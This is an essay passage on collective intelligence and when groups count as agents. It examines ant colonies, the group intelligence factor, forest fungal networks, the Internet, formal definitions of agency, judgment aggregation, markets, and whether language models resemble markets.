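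The model's assumptions nearly guarantee this result. If both sites become twice as good, discovery, recruitment and stop signals all happen twice as fast. Abandonment slows down, but for a site worth ten units it was already a hundred times slower than discovery. The simulation therefore runs almost as before, but at double speed, and the better site wins about as often. The faster decisions also roughly match the second law, Piéron's, under which reactions get faster as a stimulus gets stronger. Reina and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement with Piéron's law could be an artefact of this type of model.

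Under the third law, the Hick-Hyman law, reaction time rises in proportion to the information a subject has to process. In the textbook case, two equally likely options carry one bit of information, four carry two and eight carry three, so each doubling of the options adds the same delay. In the simulations, each extra site instead multiplied the decision time by a roughly constant factor. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement because the information to be processed can grow faster in harder tasks, but the result fits the original law only loosely.

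The evidence from real colonies is mixed and comes from ants. Reina and colleagues cite an earlier study of rock ants that looked for Weber's law and did not find it. Sasaki and colleagues found that colonies with only one nest available moved in faster when it was good than when it was poor, which is the direction Piéron's law predicts. But their colonies also decided faster with two nests than with one, contrary to Hick and Hyman's law. Honeybees may differ, since stop signals between rival scouts could slow a swarm down. People tend to spend longest choosing between similar options, although they have least to lose by getting those choices wrong. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that rock ant colonies avoid this mistake.

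### An intelligence test for groups

Intelligence tests rest on the fact that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing, and then playing checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem.

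Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. The researchers then used factor analysis to find the single underlying score that best accounts for the differences in performance. This score, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the first study and 44 per cent in the second. In intelligence tests of individuals, the equivalent score usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent.

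In the first study, *c* also predicted how well a group played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52, while the members' average score on an individual intelligence test had a correlation of only 0.18. In the second study, individual intelligence predicted how well people did on the design problem when they worked alone, but a group's average intelligence did not significantly predict how well it did. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a lower one if a few people did most of the talking. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a follow-up from 2014, found that the eyes test predicted *c* equally well in groups that worked together online, so the link does not seem to depend on sitting in the same room.

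The figure of 43 per cent sounds more impressive than it is. If five tasks had nothing in common, each would still account for 20 per cent of the variance. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.28, the main factor accounts for about

(1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 = 0.42

or 42 per cent. The headline figure therefore mostly restates a modest correlation. With a method that sets aside what is peculiar to each task, Woolley and colleagues got 31 and 35 per cent. In the first study *c* was also closely tied to the visual puzzles and the typing, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80, but only loosely to brainstorming, at 0.38. And forty groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the members' own intelligence. Across both studies together, that effect was small but statistically significant.

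Later work has weakened the claim further. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. This accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance, compared with 27 per cent for checkers in the original study. *High-performing teams* reports that a second analysis by Rowe and colleagues put the correlation for individual intelligence at only 0.06, but it had just five samples, and they thought it too early to declare *c* the better predictor. It also describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues in which a single factor fitted only well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, while planning, negotiation and creative work needed several factors.

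I expect something like *c* to survive for puzzle-like tasks, but this falls short of a capacity to reach goals in many different circumstances. *c* also measures how groups differ from one another, so nobody could calculate it for a single group with no others to compare it to.

### The forest network

Fungi live on the roots of most trees, and their threads can run from one tree to another. *Inter-plant communication through mycorrhizal networks mediates complex adaptive behaviour in plant communities* (Gorzelak, Asay and colleagues, 2015) likens these connections to neural networks and describes trees as exchanging nutrients and defence signals through them. If this is right, a forest is an information network in the sense used here.

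A 2023 review found thin field evidence for the larger claims. *Fungi between threat and promise* summarises the problem as a bias towards positive results and a habit of reading too much into them without enough evidence about causes. A researcher can feed one tree labelled carbon and later find some of it in a neighbouring tree, but the carbon may have travelled through the soil instead of the fungus. To distinguish the two routes, she needs barriers that block one and leave the other open.

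The fungal connections are not in doubt, and some ecologists think the criticism has gone too far. Klein, Rog and colleagues (2023), in *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees*, argue that laboratory experiments showed carbon moving between plants over half a century ago and that field experiments later confirmed it. Even if they are right, carbon can move between trees without any "tree talk", just as water moves between connected ponds. To show communication, a study would have to find that a signal from one tree changes what another does, and to show intelligence, that the exchange helps the forest reach some goal when conditions change. People have taken the comparison with a neural network as evidence of what the fungal network does, but it describes only how the network is connected.

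### What the Internet lacks

The ant colonies and human groups in the experiments had clear boundaries. Each worker ant came from one nest, and the researchers had put the human groups together themselves. In a forest, it is hard to find out even which trees a fungus connects. The Internet's machines are easier to trace, but a test that sometimes treats Internet users as part of the subject and sometimes as part of its surroundings is testing two different things.

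A homeless colony also has to act as a whole. If half the ants settle in one nest and half in the other, the colony has visibly failed to decide, and it may have to reunite later. Likewise, a group playing checkers can make only one move at a time. The Internet rarely has to act as a whole. If one company moves its transfers to the night and another does not, both can keep operating. The daily swing in traffic is only the sum of what the companies do, so it can shrink without any collective decision.

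Engineers record the Internet's traffic in far more detail than anyone has recorded the movements of ants. But as with Legg and Hutter's formula, they lack a standard for success. Biologists have one for ants. They know which nests ants prefer and why a good nest matters to a colony's survival, so they can tell when a colony has chosen badly.

Comparing the group with its parts is the hardest step to reproduce in information networks. A lone ant can choose a nest and a lone person can design a building, so we can see what the group adds. But a router by itself has no traffic to level, and an offline user adds nothing to the swing. Programs that can do a whole task alone suit this test better, which is one reason to look at experiments on groups of language models.

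The ant researchers also had many colonies to work with. If one behaved oddly, they could test another, and they could give a decoy to some colonies and not to others. An experimenter who changed something on the Internet could compare the Internet only with its own past, when much else was different too. Company networks would be a more practical place to start, since there are thousands of them and somebody usually knows where each one ends.

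## When do many interacting parts count as one agent?

Biologists can score an ant colony's choices because they know what it needs. An observer of the Internet first has to find out whether there is a goal, and whether it belongs to the whole network or only to some of its parts.

### Three ways to predict

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

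From the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. We predict other people this way nearly all the time, and it also works for a chess computer, which will leave a knight alone if taking it would mean losing a rook. Dennett holds that if we can reliably predict a large amount of a system's behaviour this way, the system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, whether or not anyone has looked inside it for the beliefs.

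This risks making almost everything an agent. Dennett himself applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. We can credit any system with the goal of doing whatever it does, as with the boulder that gets a perfect score for staying still. We can also credit it with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well.

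Requiring many reliable predictions rules out the silliest cases, such as a boulder, because talking about what it wants adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Knowing what people want, however, greatly helps us predict what they will do. Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by tracking every physical event, and an Earthling who predicts them from what people want. The Earthling's forecast comes true whatever turns events take along the way, which would look like a miracle to anyone who lacked the intentional stance. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett attributes this to patterns in human affairs that persist through all sorts of physical disturbance.

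The imagined levelling of Internet traffic would be a pattern of this kind. But Dennett doesn't say how many predictions are enough, so two observers could disagree about the same traffic graph.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for the same record of inputs and outputs. A *device* explanation gives the outputs directly, as a list of what the system does in each situation. An *agent* explanation gives a goal, and one works out the outputs by asking what would serve that goal best, with some allowance for mistakes. If both kinds start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

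P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour under all the agent explanations, and M_d is the same average for the device explanations. These averages can give simpler explanations more weight. One natural weight is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the explanation's length in bits, so an explanation contributes more if it is short and predicts the behaviour accurately.

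Suppose a thermostat's rule, "heat below 20 degrees, otherwise stop", takes 12 bits to write down, and so does the goal "keep the room close to 20 degrees". Both explanations predict every click of the switch, so M_g and M_d are both 2^(−12), and the thermostat has a probability of 1/2 of being an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore say it is on the "knife edge". Watching it for another year would not change the probability, because both explanations would predict the same clicks. Writing them in a different language could change it. If the goal took two bits fewer, the probability would be 0.8, and if it took two bits more, 0.2.

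Systems that only react can still count as agents. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a network that proposes good moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing a huge number of seemingly arbitrary settings, but its goal of winning at go can be described very briefly.

Orseau and colleagues tried a version of their formula on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device explanation was a fixed rule for choosing the triangle's next move based only on the square in front of it and its last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. The agent explanations involved only four goals, one for each balloon.

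When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanations by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanations by about 940 to 1. The odds also favoured the agent explanations, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like a device until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals occasionally. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, neither kind of explanation fitted well, and the formula gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device.

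The result depends on which explanations the observer includes. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "stay next to a wall" was not among the four goals it considered. "Do whatever best serves this goal" is also a fairly short program, so if any program can be a device explanation, every agent can be explained as a device by a program that is longer by only a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time agent explanations need for planning, so it could make everything look like an agent. They propose to compensate by counting the length of each goal twice. They describe the final probability as subjective, which seems right.

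For Internet traffic, a device explanation might be that programs run at night because bandwidth is cheap then. This is short and accurate, but it would need an extra clause if a regulator banned the discounts. If each new obstacle adds 10 bits to the device explanation, three obstacles shift the odds by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, towards a goal of level traffic. But that goal predicts only the size of the swing in traffic, so if the outputs are individual messages and search results, it predicts hardly any of them. As with Legg and Hutter's score, somebody also has to identify the inputs and outputs before applying the formula.

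### What it would do if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe to argue that we can't recognise agents only from what they actually do. The rock fits the goal of stopping the water perfectly, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

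To apply this definition, an observer lists the variables in a system, such as what a mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets any cheese. A rule determines each variable's value, and the observer experiments on these rules. To test whether variable D is a decision and W is its goal, she takes three steps.

1. She changes the rule for W while keeping every rule except D's fixed, and checks whether the rule for D changes in response.
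2. She stops W from affecting anything else and tries again. If the rule for D still responds, then W matters for its own sake and is not just a means to something further.
3. She stops D from affecting anything else and tries again. If the rule for D no longer responds, then it was responding earlier because of what D could achieve.

The comparison in the first step is

P(D's rule | do(W's rule = w)) ≠ P(D's rule | do(W's rule = w′))

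where "do" means that the observer sets the rule herself. If a pair of variables passes all three steps, D is a decision and W is what the decision is for.

Kenton and colleagues put their mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

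0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, these chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will set off to the left. It will do the same if someone moves the cheese. But if someone carries it to a random square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to respond to the position of the cheese at all.

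Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for most programs that learn from rewards. The training process would have produced a different program in a different world, but the finished program doesn't adapt once its settings are frozen.

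AlphaGo's move-proposing network is therefore presumably an agent on Orseau and colleagues' account but, once frozen, not on Kenton and colleagues'. Orseau and colleagues' account is useful for predicting the network's next move, since we can assume that it is trying to win. Kenton and colleagues' is useful to someone who changes the rules of go and needs to know that the network will carry on as before. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* for systems of people and AI programs, under the name "functional agency", to distinguish it from anything to do with experience.

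The three steps would also help with Internet traffic. Suppose one region is busiest at night, so moving transfers to the night widens the gap between its busy and quiet hours. If transfers there move to the day instead, something is adapting. But companies that only wanted cheap bandwidth would also move them, because prices rise when the cables are busy. The observer could then keep the price the same at all hours. If transfers still moved to the quiet hours and the companies gained nothing else by it, level traffic would look like a goal in its own right. If they stopped moving, it was a by-product of saving money.

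### Replacing many choosers with one

When a person and a robot assistant share a goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as a fault because there are two agents. But a group can sometimes behave as one agent even though its members are agents too. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) tried to define exactly when this happens.

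They build two models of the same group. The detailed model contains every member, with that member's own choices and goals. The simple model has one chooser with one goal. The group is a collective agent if the simple model correctly predicts what the group does, including what it does after somebody intervenes. In symbols,

P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y))

V is what happens in the detailed model, and τ summarises it, for example by adding up every member's spending. V* is what happens in the simple model. An intervention y on the members, such as a tax, has a counterpart ω(y) in the simple model, such as a change in what the single chooser wants. One correct prediction could be luck, so the equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers.

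Many philosophers require the members of a collective agent to share intentions or keep one another in mind, but Jørgensen and colleagues require only that the predictions succeed. On their account, people could belong to a collective agent for years without knowing it.

In the main version of Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, a chooser is goal-directed if, in all circumstances, it picks a strategy that best serves its goal. A chooser with a constant goal, one that gives every outcome the same value, counts as goal-directed whatever it picks. The researchers note that a model with a constant goal makes no false predictions only because it makes no real ones. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it would follow different strategies in at least two sets of circumstances. Taking different actions is not enough, so a thermostat does not qualify by itself. It heats a cold room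 and leaves a warm one alone, but it follows the same rule in both cases.

This requirement is too weak to exclude a thermostat with a loose dial that slips whenever a lorry goes by. The thermostat's rule changes with circumstances, and a constant goal still fits everything it does, so it technically meets the definition. To exclude it, we must also require that the goal rule out some behaviour.

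The main example of a collective agent is the *actor-critic*, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's only goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither has the goal of getting the reward, but together they act as an agent that does, much as a diner who always orders what an accurate guidebook rates highest will eat well even if the diner only follows the ratings and the guidebook's author cares only about being right.

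Suppose that a good state of the world brings a reward with probability 0.8 and a bad state with probability 0.2. Action A leads to the good state with probability 0.1, and action B with probability 0.7. An accurate critic will forecast

A: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

B: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

and the actor will choose B. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the forecasts become 0.74 and 0.38, and the actor will choose A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested treating the pair as one agent, but without a proof that this was justified.

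The proof covers only a single decision with a perfectly accurate critic. In that case, under a standard analysis of incentives, neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state of the world, yet together they choose whichever action brings about the more rewarding state. An engineer who checked each machine in a network separately for unwanted goals could likewise miss a goal that belonged to several machines together.

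Members that share a goal may still not form a collective agent. Suppose two people each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there, as the groups in Watson's model did. One agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 for both. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the pair is not a single agent of this kind, though it would become one if each person chose on the assumption that the other would adjust. The actor and the critic do form one agent, even though their goals differ.

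Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent when three conditions all hold. First, every member follows a fixed rule, meaning one that would stay the same whatever changed elsewhere. Second, the simple model keeps all the information about what the members respond to. Third, every change one could make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The group's rule is then fixed too, so the group cannot adapt.

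A house with two rooms shows why the theorem needs the condition about information. Each room has a thermostat that turns on its heating below 20 degrees, and a simple model of the house records only the average temperature. When the average is 20 degrees, both rooms might be at 20 with the heating off, or one might be at 15 with its heating on while the other is at 25. Someone who saw only the average would think the house responded to the same temperature in different ways, although neither thermostat had changed its rule.

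The theorem could apply to a network of simple switches whose settings never change, but not to the Internet as a whole, because users change their habits and engineers rewrite the rules. Programs that learn are a less clear case. Even if the learning method is fixed, a program's behaviour changes from month to month, so whether its rule counts as fixed depends on the period the observer considers.

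### Five countries vote on pollution

To try their account on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's benefit is

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

Here q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. The numbers a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from pollution at home up to a point, and everyone suffers from the total. The researchers then lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. For each change, they worked out an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by voting differently.

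In the simple model, each country is a single chooser with the same kind of formula and its own values A, B and D. If it does the best it can given what the other countries do, it will choose

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in their country's preferences. The researchers then tested the model on 500 new interventions. They compared it with a baseline that ignored the intervention and always predicted the original level of pollution. These are the average errors, summed over the five countries:

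| How each country decides | Error with one chooser per country | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses whatever gives its citizens the highest total benefit. In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. With a random dictator, the country follows the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen on everything.

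The model was bound to work for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, because adding up formulas of this kind gives another of the same kind, so a country that maximises the total behaves exactly like a single agent. The error of 0.062 therefore shows only how well the neural network learned the translation. The result for median voting is more informative because a country that follows the middle vote isn't guaranteed to behave like a single agent. Treating it as one still removed 89 per cent of the baseline's error. An error of 0.142 is small compared with the total pollution, which is roughly eight units given the ranges the researchers used for a, b and d.

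The random dictator is harder to interpret. In any one vote, the country follows the dictator's preferences perfectly, so it is as much of an agent as the dictator is. But it has no goal that lasts from one vote to the next. The formal definition compares probabilities, while the simulation scored single predictions, which can't do well when the dictator is chosen at random. A model with one chooser whose goal changed at random might have described these countries quite well.

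The baseline also ignores the intervention, so it is very easy to beat when the outcome is not random. An ordinary statistical model with no agents might have predicted the median votes just as accurately. Without that comparison, we know that a single chooser is a good summary of each country, but not whether it is good because it treats the country as an agent.

The researchers call the simulation a proof of concept, and it relies on several assumptions. They assumed that the votes reach an equilibrium, that countries follow the same kind of formula as citizens, and that an intervention changes how much a country gains from its own pollution but not how much it minds the total. Because each country votes on a single number, the simulation also avoids the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another. Most importantly, the researchers knew which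 citizens belonged to which country, and nobody has such a list for the Internet.

### Moving the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no such list could be the only correct one. For them, an agent has a boundary, produces its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on the observer's choices, which they call a reference frame.

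They take an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. We might count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. The source of an action also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out a real decision, Kenton and colleagues' procedure can label one of its effects as the decision instead. Whether something has a goal depends on what we count as one, since we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. And a working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule has to change.

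I think Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but it is not arbitrary, because each choice has only one right answer. The same is true of agency if we judge it by prediction. Once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and the standard of accuracy, there is a fact about whether a model with one chooser predicts what happens after new interventions. This is close to Dennett's own view that beliefs are objective, although we can detect them only by adopting the intentional stance.

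The comparison with trains is imperfect, because we can convert a speed from one frame to another and nobody knows how to do this for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as one possible principle.

Nobody can therefore determine whether the Internet is an agent until they say where it ends. An observer could test several boundaries and get different results without contradiction. If traffic stays level only because engineers respond to every obstacle, the machines alone would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, but the machines and engineers together might pass it.

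An observer who can move the boundary can also easily find agents that are not there. Thirty companies can form more than a billion different groups, and the combined traffic of some of these groups will look purposeful by chance. An observer who searches through them should choose a group by how it responds to some disturbances, then test it on others. She should also check whether the group still looks like an agent when she moves a few companies in or out. A large ant colony can still find a nest after losing a dozen workers. If leaving out one company makes the apparent agent disappear, she has good reason to look at what that company was doing.

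## Does the intelligence belong to the network or to the people in it?

A woman asks an online forum why her bread keeps collapsing, and a retired baker replies that she is letting the dough rise for too long. Other users vote his answer to the top of the page, and for years afterwards a search engine sends people with the same problem there. The baker did the thinking, although to all of them the Internet seems to know about bread.

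People wrote nearly everything clever on the Internet, or wrote the programs that produced it, so Kelly thought anyone looking for the network's own intelligence would have to filter out human signals. Even if a network passes every test for an agent, its members might supply all of its intelligence. Still, the woman had never heard of the baker and he was not looking for her, so something other than their own thinking brought them together.

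### A verdict that most of the judges reject

One argument for crediting the whole starts with a vote. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court of three judges that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and must clear him otherwise. The judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
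| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a court that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself. It would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it and that he is not liable. To answer all three questions consistently, the court has to adopt at least one view that two of its three judges reject. If it votes only on the contract and the breach and derives the verdict from those results, it finds the defendant liable.

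A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the group votes on the conditions separately and acts on the results, it will make the sacrifice.

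Requiring a larger or smaller majority does not help. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it works with any consistent opinions the members might have, counts all members equally and applies the same rule to every question. For example, two of the three judges support each of the statements "there was a contract", "he breached it" and "he is not liable", so a procedure that only counts supporters must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the court holds that there was no contract and no breach, but that the defendant is liable.

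Real groups avoid the problem by giving something up, and only some of the ways they do this leave the group with a view of its own. If one judge decides everything, the court's views are hers. Majority voting avoids the problem when an odd number of members can be lined up so that the yes votes on each question are all at one end, but the group's views are then exactly those of the member in the middle. With three questions, the court could also accept only statements with more than two-thirds support, but in this case no statement would pass. If the court gives some questions priority and lets the answers to those settle the rest, it ends up with a view that most of its judges reject.

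In that case, we cannot work out the verdict by counting the judges who think the defendant liable. Suppose that in another trial all three judges agree there was a contract, but only one finds a breach. Again one judge in three would find the defendant liable, but this time the court clears him. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2008) conclude that a group's view on one question depends on its members' whole sets of views, and they see nothing mysterious in this.

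*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that such cases do not establish their further claim that we cannot predict a group agent from facts about its members. Anyone who knows the court's rule and the six votes on the contract and the breach, for instance, can work out the verdict.

The Internet avoids the dilemma only because nobody requires it to be consistent. A court has to give one verdict, and a political party that promised lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June must eventually decide whether to cut something else. The Internet carries advice both for and against a long rise for bread, and has no procedure for choosing between them. The argument therefore applies to many of the companies and committees that use the network, but not to the network as a whole.

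### What the price of tin carries

Markets coordinate people without requiring them to agree. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek supposes that tin becomes scarce, because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and tens of thousands of strangers use less tin or switch to something else without needing to know which of these happened.

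Suppose three manufacturers each buy ten tonnes of tin a month. A canner would switch to glass jars if tin cost more than $22 a kilo, a solder maker would change its alloy at $30, and an organ builder would keep buying up to $40. When a mine closes and the monthly supply falls by ten tonnes, the price passes $22 and the canner switches. A planner who knew all three limits and wanted to give up the least valuable use of tin would also have chosen canning, but there was no planner, and none of the manufacturers knew the others' limits.

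Hayek says it is more than a metaphor to call prices "a system of telecommunications". Prices let a network act on information that no member has in full, but they carry very little of it. A tin price of $23 is the same whether a mine has flooded or a car maker has found a new use for the metal, so the market can respond to a shortage without holding any record of its cause.

The members also have to know their own business. The canner knows about glass jars, and a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty. Hayek thought economists undervalued this kind of local knowledge. The price makes its own contribution by fitting people's decisions together. Hayek said that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution, but he did not claim that the market has a mind.

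### Who hired Sally?

The philosopher Robert Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, asks what we gain by saying that a company intends something. He sets consciousness aside and looks for cognitive states, meaning states that help cause intelligent behaviour. In his example, Microsoft has hired Sally, who has a letter of offer, an office key and a salary. Members of the hiring committee voted for her, people in human resources talked to one another, and somebody sent the letter. These individual actions explain everything about her appointment, so a further intention belonging to Microsoft itself would be "gratuitous". Unless there is some other reason to believe in group cognitive states, Rupert tentatively concludes that they do not exist.

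The psychologists Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that this reasoning would rule out Sally's mind too, since her nerve cells could in principle explain everything she does. Rupert answers that each of us has first-hand evidence of having a mind, but he puts more weight on the argument that describing Sally only in terms of nerve cells would lose patterns that psychology captures. Two people who want the same job, for example, may have little in common at the level of their cells. Explaining Microsoft through its employees loses no such patterns, because it replaces one set of beliefs and intentions with another.

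Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that Rupert's explanation is simpler. If simplicity means positing few kinds of thing, group minds don't make an explanation less simple, because they only add more beliefs and intentions to a world that already has them. If it means positing few individual things, Rupert's explanation seems simpler. This kind of simplicity can matter. When Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to account for energy missing from radioactive decay, a million tiny neutrinos would have fitted the data as well as one, but one seemed the more reasonable guess. Sprevak and Statham argue that neither this measure nor elegance counts against group minds.

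Their point about kinds works only if a company's intentions are of the same kind as Sally's, and there are obvious differences between them. When Sally turns on a light, her decision ends in a routine movement of her arm, whereas a decision by Microsoft is carried out by employees who make further decisions of their own. Rupert (2019) examines the fallback position that group and individual states are different species of cognitive state. Anyone who adopts it has introduced a new kind of thing after all.

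Rupert allows that an automated factory might carry out a company's decisions much as a body carries out a person's. His argument is also less persuasive where nobody wants the overall result. The committee wanted to hire Sally, but no user or engineer in the traffic example wants traffic to be level. Rupert could still explain each change by somebody's wish for cheap bandwidth and the machines that person used. That explanation would be enough if those wishes also predicted what happened after the next ban.

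Much of this dispute is about whether to attribute beliefs and intentions to groups. Even on Rupert's account, Sally would have no office if nobody had relayed the committee's vote. One can reject group minds entirely and still accept that connected people can do things they could not do separately.

### Two people in a mammoth

Chalmers suggests that a nation's members do nearly all of its thinking. To illustrate this, Schwitzgebel takes the anthead, an imagined mammoth with ten million insects inside it, and replaces the insects with two tiny people who sit in its hump and talk constantly. If this mammoth said something interesting about Shakespeare, the likely reason would be that one of the two people had read him. Their conversation would coordinate its legs, but it would be odd to say that the mammoth had a third intellect of its own.

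Schwitzgebel replies that the parts of an ordinary animal may do most of its thinking too. A rabbit's visual system might do nearly all the work of detecting a snake and then send the result to the rest of the animal. Some theories similarly describe the human mind as specialised systems that compete to spread their results. He adds that two people in conversation exchange far less information than 300 million Americans do.

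The amount of information seems irrelevant, since 300 million people can exchange an enormous amount of gossip without getting better at anything. The rabbit is a more useful example, because it escapes only if the eyes that see danger are connected to the legs that run. The two people in the hump could depend on each other in the same way if one knew where the food was and only the other knew how to steer. If intelligence is the capacity to reach goals, the cleverness of the parts matters less than whether the whole can reach goals that the parts cannot reach separately.

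### Language models as markets

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans raised a similar doubt about large AI models. They argued that these models are not agents and are better compared to markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what many others know. The price of tin reduces the circumstances of everyone who uses it to one number, and training reduces the writing of millions of people to the settings of a language model. When the model explains why bread collapses, it draws on what bakers and their customers have written.

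This is a good account of where a model's information comes from, but it does not settle who is intelligent. If a student who learned all her chemistry from books works out the answer to a new problem, she has still solved it herself. Whether a model does the same depends on how it handles problems that differ from those in its training, and the comparison with a market does not show this.

The comparison with the price of tin also fits a single answer better than it fits an AI agent, which, unlike a price, has a task and tries something else when a step fails. An agent can deserve credit for how it reaches a goal even if, as a defender of the comparison can say, it borrowed that goal from the person who gave it the task. In the same way, a taxi driver deserves the credit for finding a way round a closed road, even though his passenger chose the destination.

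### Cutting, shuffling and slowing the links

We can find out what a network contributes by keeping the same members and changing only the links between them. In some tasks, the links barely affect the result. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, which criticises the step from joint problem-solving to a group that thinks, cites a classic list of group tasks. The list begins with additive tasks, where the result is the sum of the members' contributions. If ten people each pick the apples in their own row, they will pick about as many whether or not they talk to one another.

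When a question has a right answer, even people who never speak can beat their own average. Suppose three people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If a clerk collects their answers and takes the majority, the chance that it is right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

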